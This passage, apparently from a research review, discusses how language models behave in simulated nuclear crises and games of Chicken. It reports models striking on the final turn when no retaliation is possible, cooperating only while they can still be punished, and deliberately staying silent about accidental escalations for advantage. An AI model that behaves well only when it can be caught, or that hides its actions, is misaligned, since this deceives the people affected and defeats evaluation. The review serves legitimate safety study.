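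GPT-5.2 went from losing every game to winning three quarters of them, including all three against Claude. Its average action rose from 78 on the ladder, just below a full-scale conventional assault, to 200, beyond moving nuclear weapons to the front. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", used a nuclear weapon and won.

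This move was sensible under the rules because the opponent cannot retaliate on the final turn. Game theorists would expect the same reasoning to apply to earlier turns, as in the chain-store paradox, but GPT-5.2 mostly waited until the deadline was near. Its opponents had come to predict restraint and were badly wrong. Before one of these attacks, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's history of empty threats might make a real one hard to recognize, but still predicted that it would not attack.

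Affonso found a similar effect in a cleaner setting. In ten-round cooperation games whose length the players knew, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth. GPT-4.1 dropped from 47% to under 2%, while Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed, going from 56% to 57%. These were not games of Chicken, but they confirm that some models behave well only while someone can still punish them, which a test that stops before the last round would miss.

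Payne's comparison is harder to interpret, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. The open-ended games were about keeping allies or about a rising power challenging a declining one. In one deadline game, intelligence agencies warned of an imminent nuclear attack and, according to the prompt, whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, defeat would mean the destruction of the regime, and the prompt included the words "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the story. Running the same story with and without a deadline would separate them.

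### Choices and accidents

Some of the escalation was accidental. Whenever a leader chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with one up to three steps higher. Only that leader knew about the accident. This mirrors Schelling's point that a threat may be carried out without anyone deciding to do so. Such accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games.

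All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, in the scenario about an imminent attack. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. It had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the simulation raised both to the maximum. Both games ended on that turn, so luck may have contributed to GPT-5.2's record under deadlines. Claude never went beyond threatening to destroy the enemy's cities.

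GPT-5.2 was hardly restrained in those two games, since multiple nuclear strikes would be a catastrophe. But deliberately starting a total war is a different fault from knowingly risking one, and better judgement about risk might be enough to correct the second fault.

No model told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident, although the prompts invited them to consider doing so. Several identified an advantage in keeping quiet. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that the other side might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. The models tended to treat their opponents' accidents as deliberate and to attribute them to the opponent's character, even though they had escalated by accident themselves.

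A rival might not have believed a leader who admitted an accident, since an aggressor would say the same thing. Leaders in the Cuban missile crisis could exchange letters and send envoys, but the models could make only a brief public statement each turn, with no way to prove it.

### Why are models cautious in one setting and aggressive in another?

In experiments by Cobben and colleagues, most models swerved in games of Chicken presented as stories, many of them about serious dangers. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories about Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, models became more self-interested and reached the best joint outcome 10.6 percentage points less often on average. When the researchers removed the story altogether, most models defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma. These results contradict the idea that models are careful with abstract payoffs and reckless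 when they have a story to act out.

A story's content seems to matter more than its presence. A story about two payment networks mentions the customers and regulators who will suffer, which may lead a model to account for harms that a table of numbers leaves out. Cobben and colleagues found that reasoning from four models more often included concern for everyone's welfare when the outcome was good, and talk of maximising the model's own payoff when it was bad.

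Payne's stories pushed in the other direction. Leaders were told that backing down would make allies defect, or that appearing weak would invite challenges around the world. One leader's profile described him as unpredictable, cunning and tolerant of risk, with a doctrine of massive retaliation. When a model playing this leader writes that its unpredictability is a strategic asset, it may only be following the profile. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and that the differences between models persisted whichever side they took. That is good evidence that the models have different tendencies, but it doesn't show how aggressive any of them would have been with a milder script.

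The range of available actions also matters. A driver in Chicken can only swerve or go straight, and the danger of going straight is obvious, whereas a leader with 30 options can escalate one step at a time. Each step looks modest compared with the one before, and the rules reward whoever is slightly ahead. Over a dozen turns, this can lead to a nuclear strike that the same model might have rejected at the start. Payne's simulation combined all these features, so we can't tell which mattered most.

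An AI agent negotiating for a company would probably face a mix of the two settings. It would have instructions about its role and a history with the other side, and could raise the pressure gradually. But its owner would suffer real losses from a breakdown, which Payne's scoring largely left out.

### How much weight can the numbers bear?

Payne's tournament is small. GPT-5.2 won 6 of its 12 games against other models but lost all four without a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, there would be a 3% chance that its six losses included all four of those games. Claude won 8 of its 12 games, including all six without a deadline, and the same calculation also gives 3%. The reversal is therefore probably real, but no one predicted it beforehand, and the two results are not independent because Claude and GPT-5.2 played six of their twelve games against each other.

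Some of Payne's other conclusions rest on single games. He argues that credibility can speed up a conflict, because two copies of Claude that found each other credible reached the nuclear level by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they spent 40 turns avoiding a nuclear exchange. The more natural reading is that credibility makes an opponent's intentions clearer, and the result depends on those intentions.

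Affonso's study is far larger, with 51,906 games, but the most capable models played few of them. They played each game only once against each of several simple programs, such as one that copies the other player's last move, and never played each other. Their behaviour in Chicken is therefore weak evidence of what two advanced models would do if each tried to outwit the other.

Developers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones, and the older results are a poor guide to the new models. Affonso found that cooperation rose from 23% with GPT-5.3 to 48% with GPT-5.4, but fell from 56% with Gemini 3 Pro to 36% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. If one minor update can change a model's behaviour this much, a firm needs to retest its negotiating agent after every update. An opponent that has learned to expect the agent to back down could also be wrong after an update.

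### Could any of these agents bind themselves?

None of the three studies let a model make a binding commitment of its own. Affonso's players chose an action each round. Cobben and colleagues told models about contracts that the other side had supposedly signed and, in a separate condition, about penalties that both sides had accepted. The models had no say in either. Payne's leaders could promise or threaten whatever they liked and then do something else.

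The program-writing experiments described earlier come closer, because a program runs as written once a model has submitted it, but neither of their games was Chicken. The learning agent that taught its opponent to swerve did play Chicken, and its slow learning rate worked like a commitment, but the researchers had set that rate. In the surrogate-goal experiment, models responded to threats that no agent had made. These experiments did not test whether a capable model would choose to throw away its steering wheel if it could, or whether another would notice in time.

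There is even less evidence from outside the laboratory. There seems to be no documented case of one deployed AI agent extorting another. This is only mildly reassuring, because successful extortion would be hard to spot. As in Nash's model of bargaining, the records might show only a lopsided deal.
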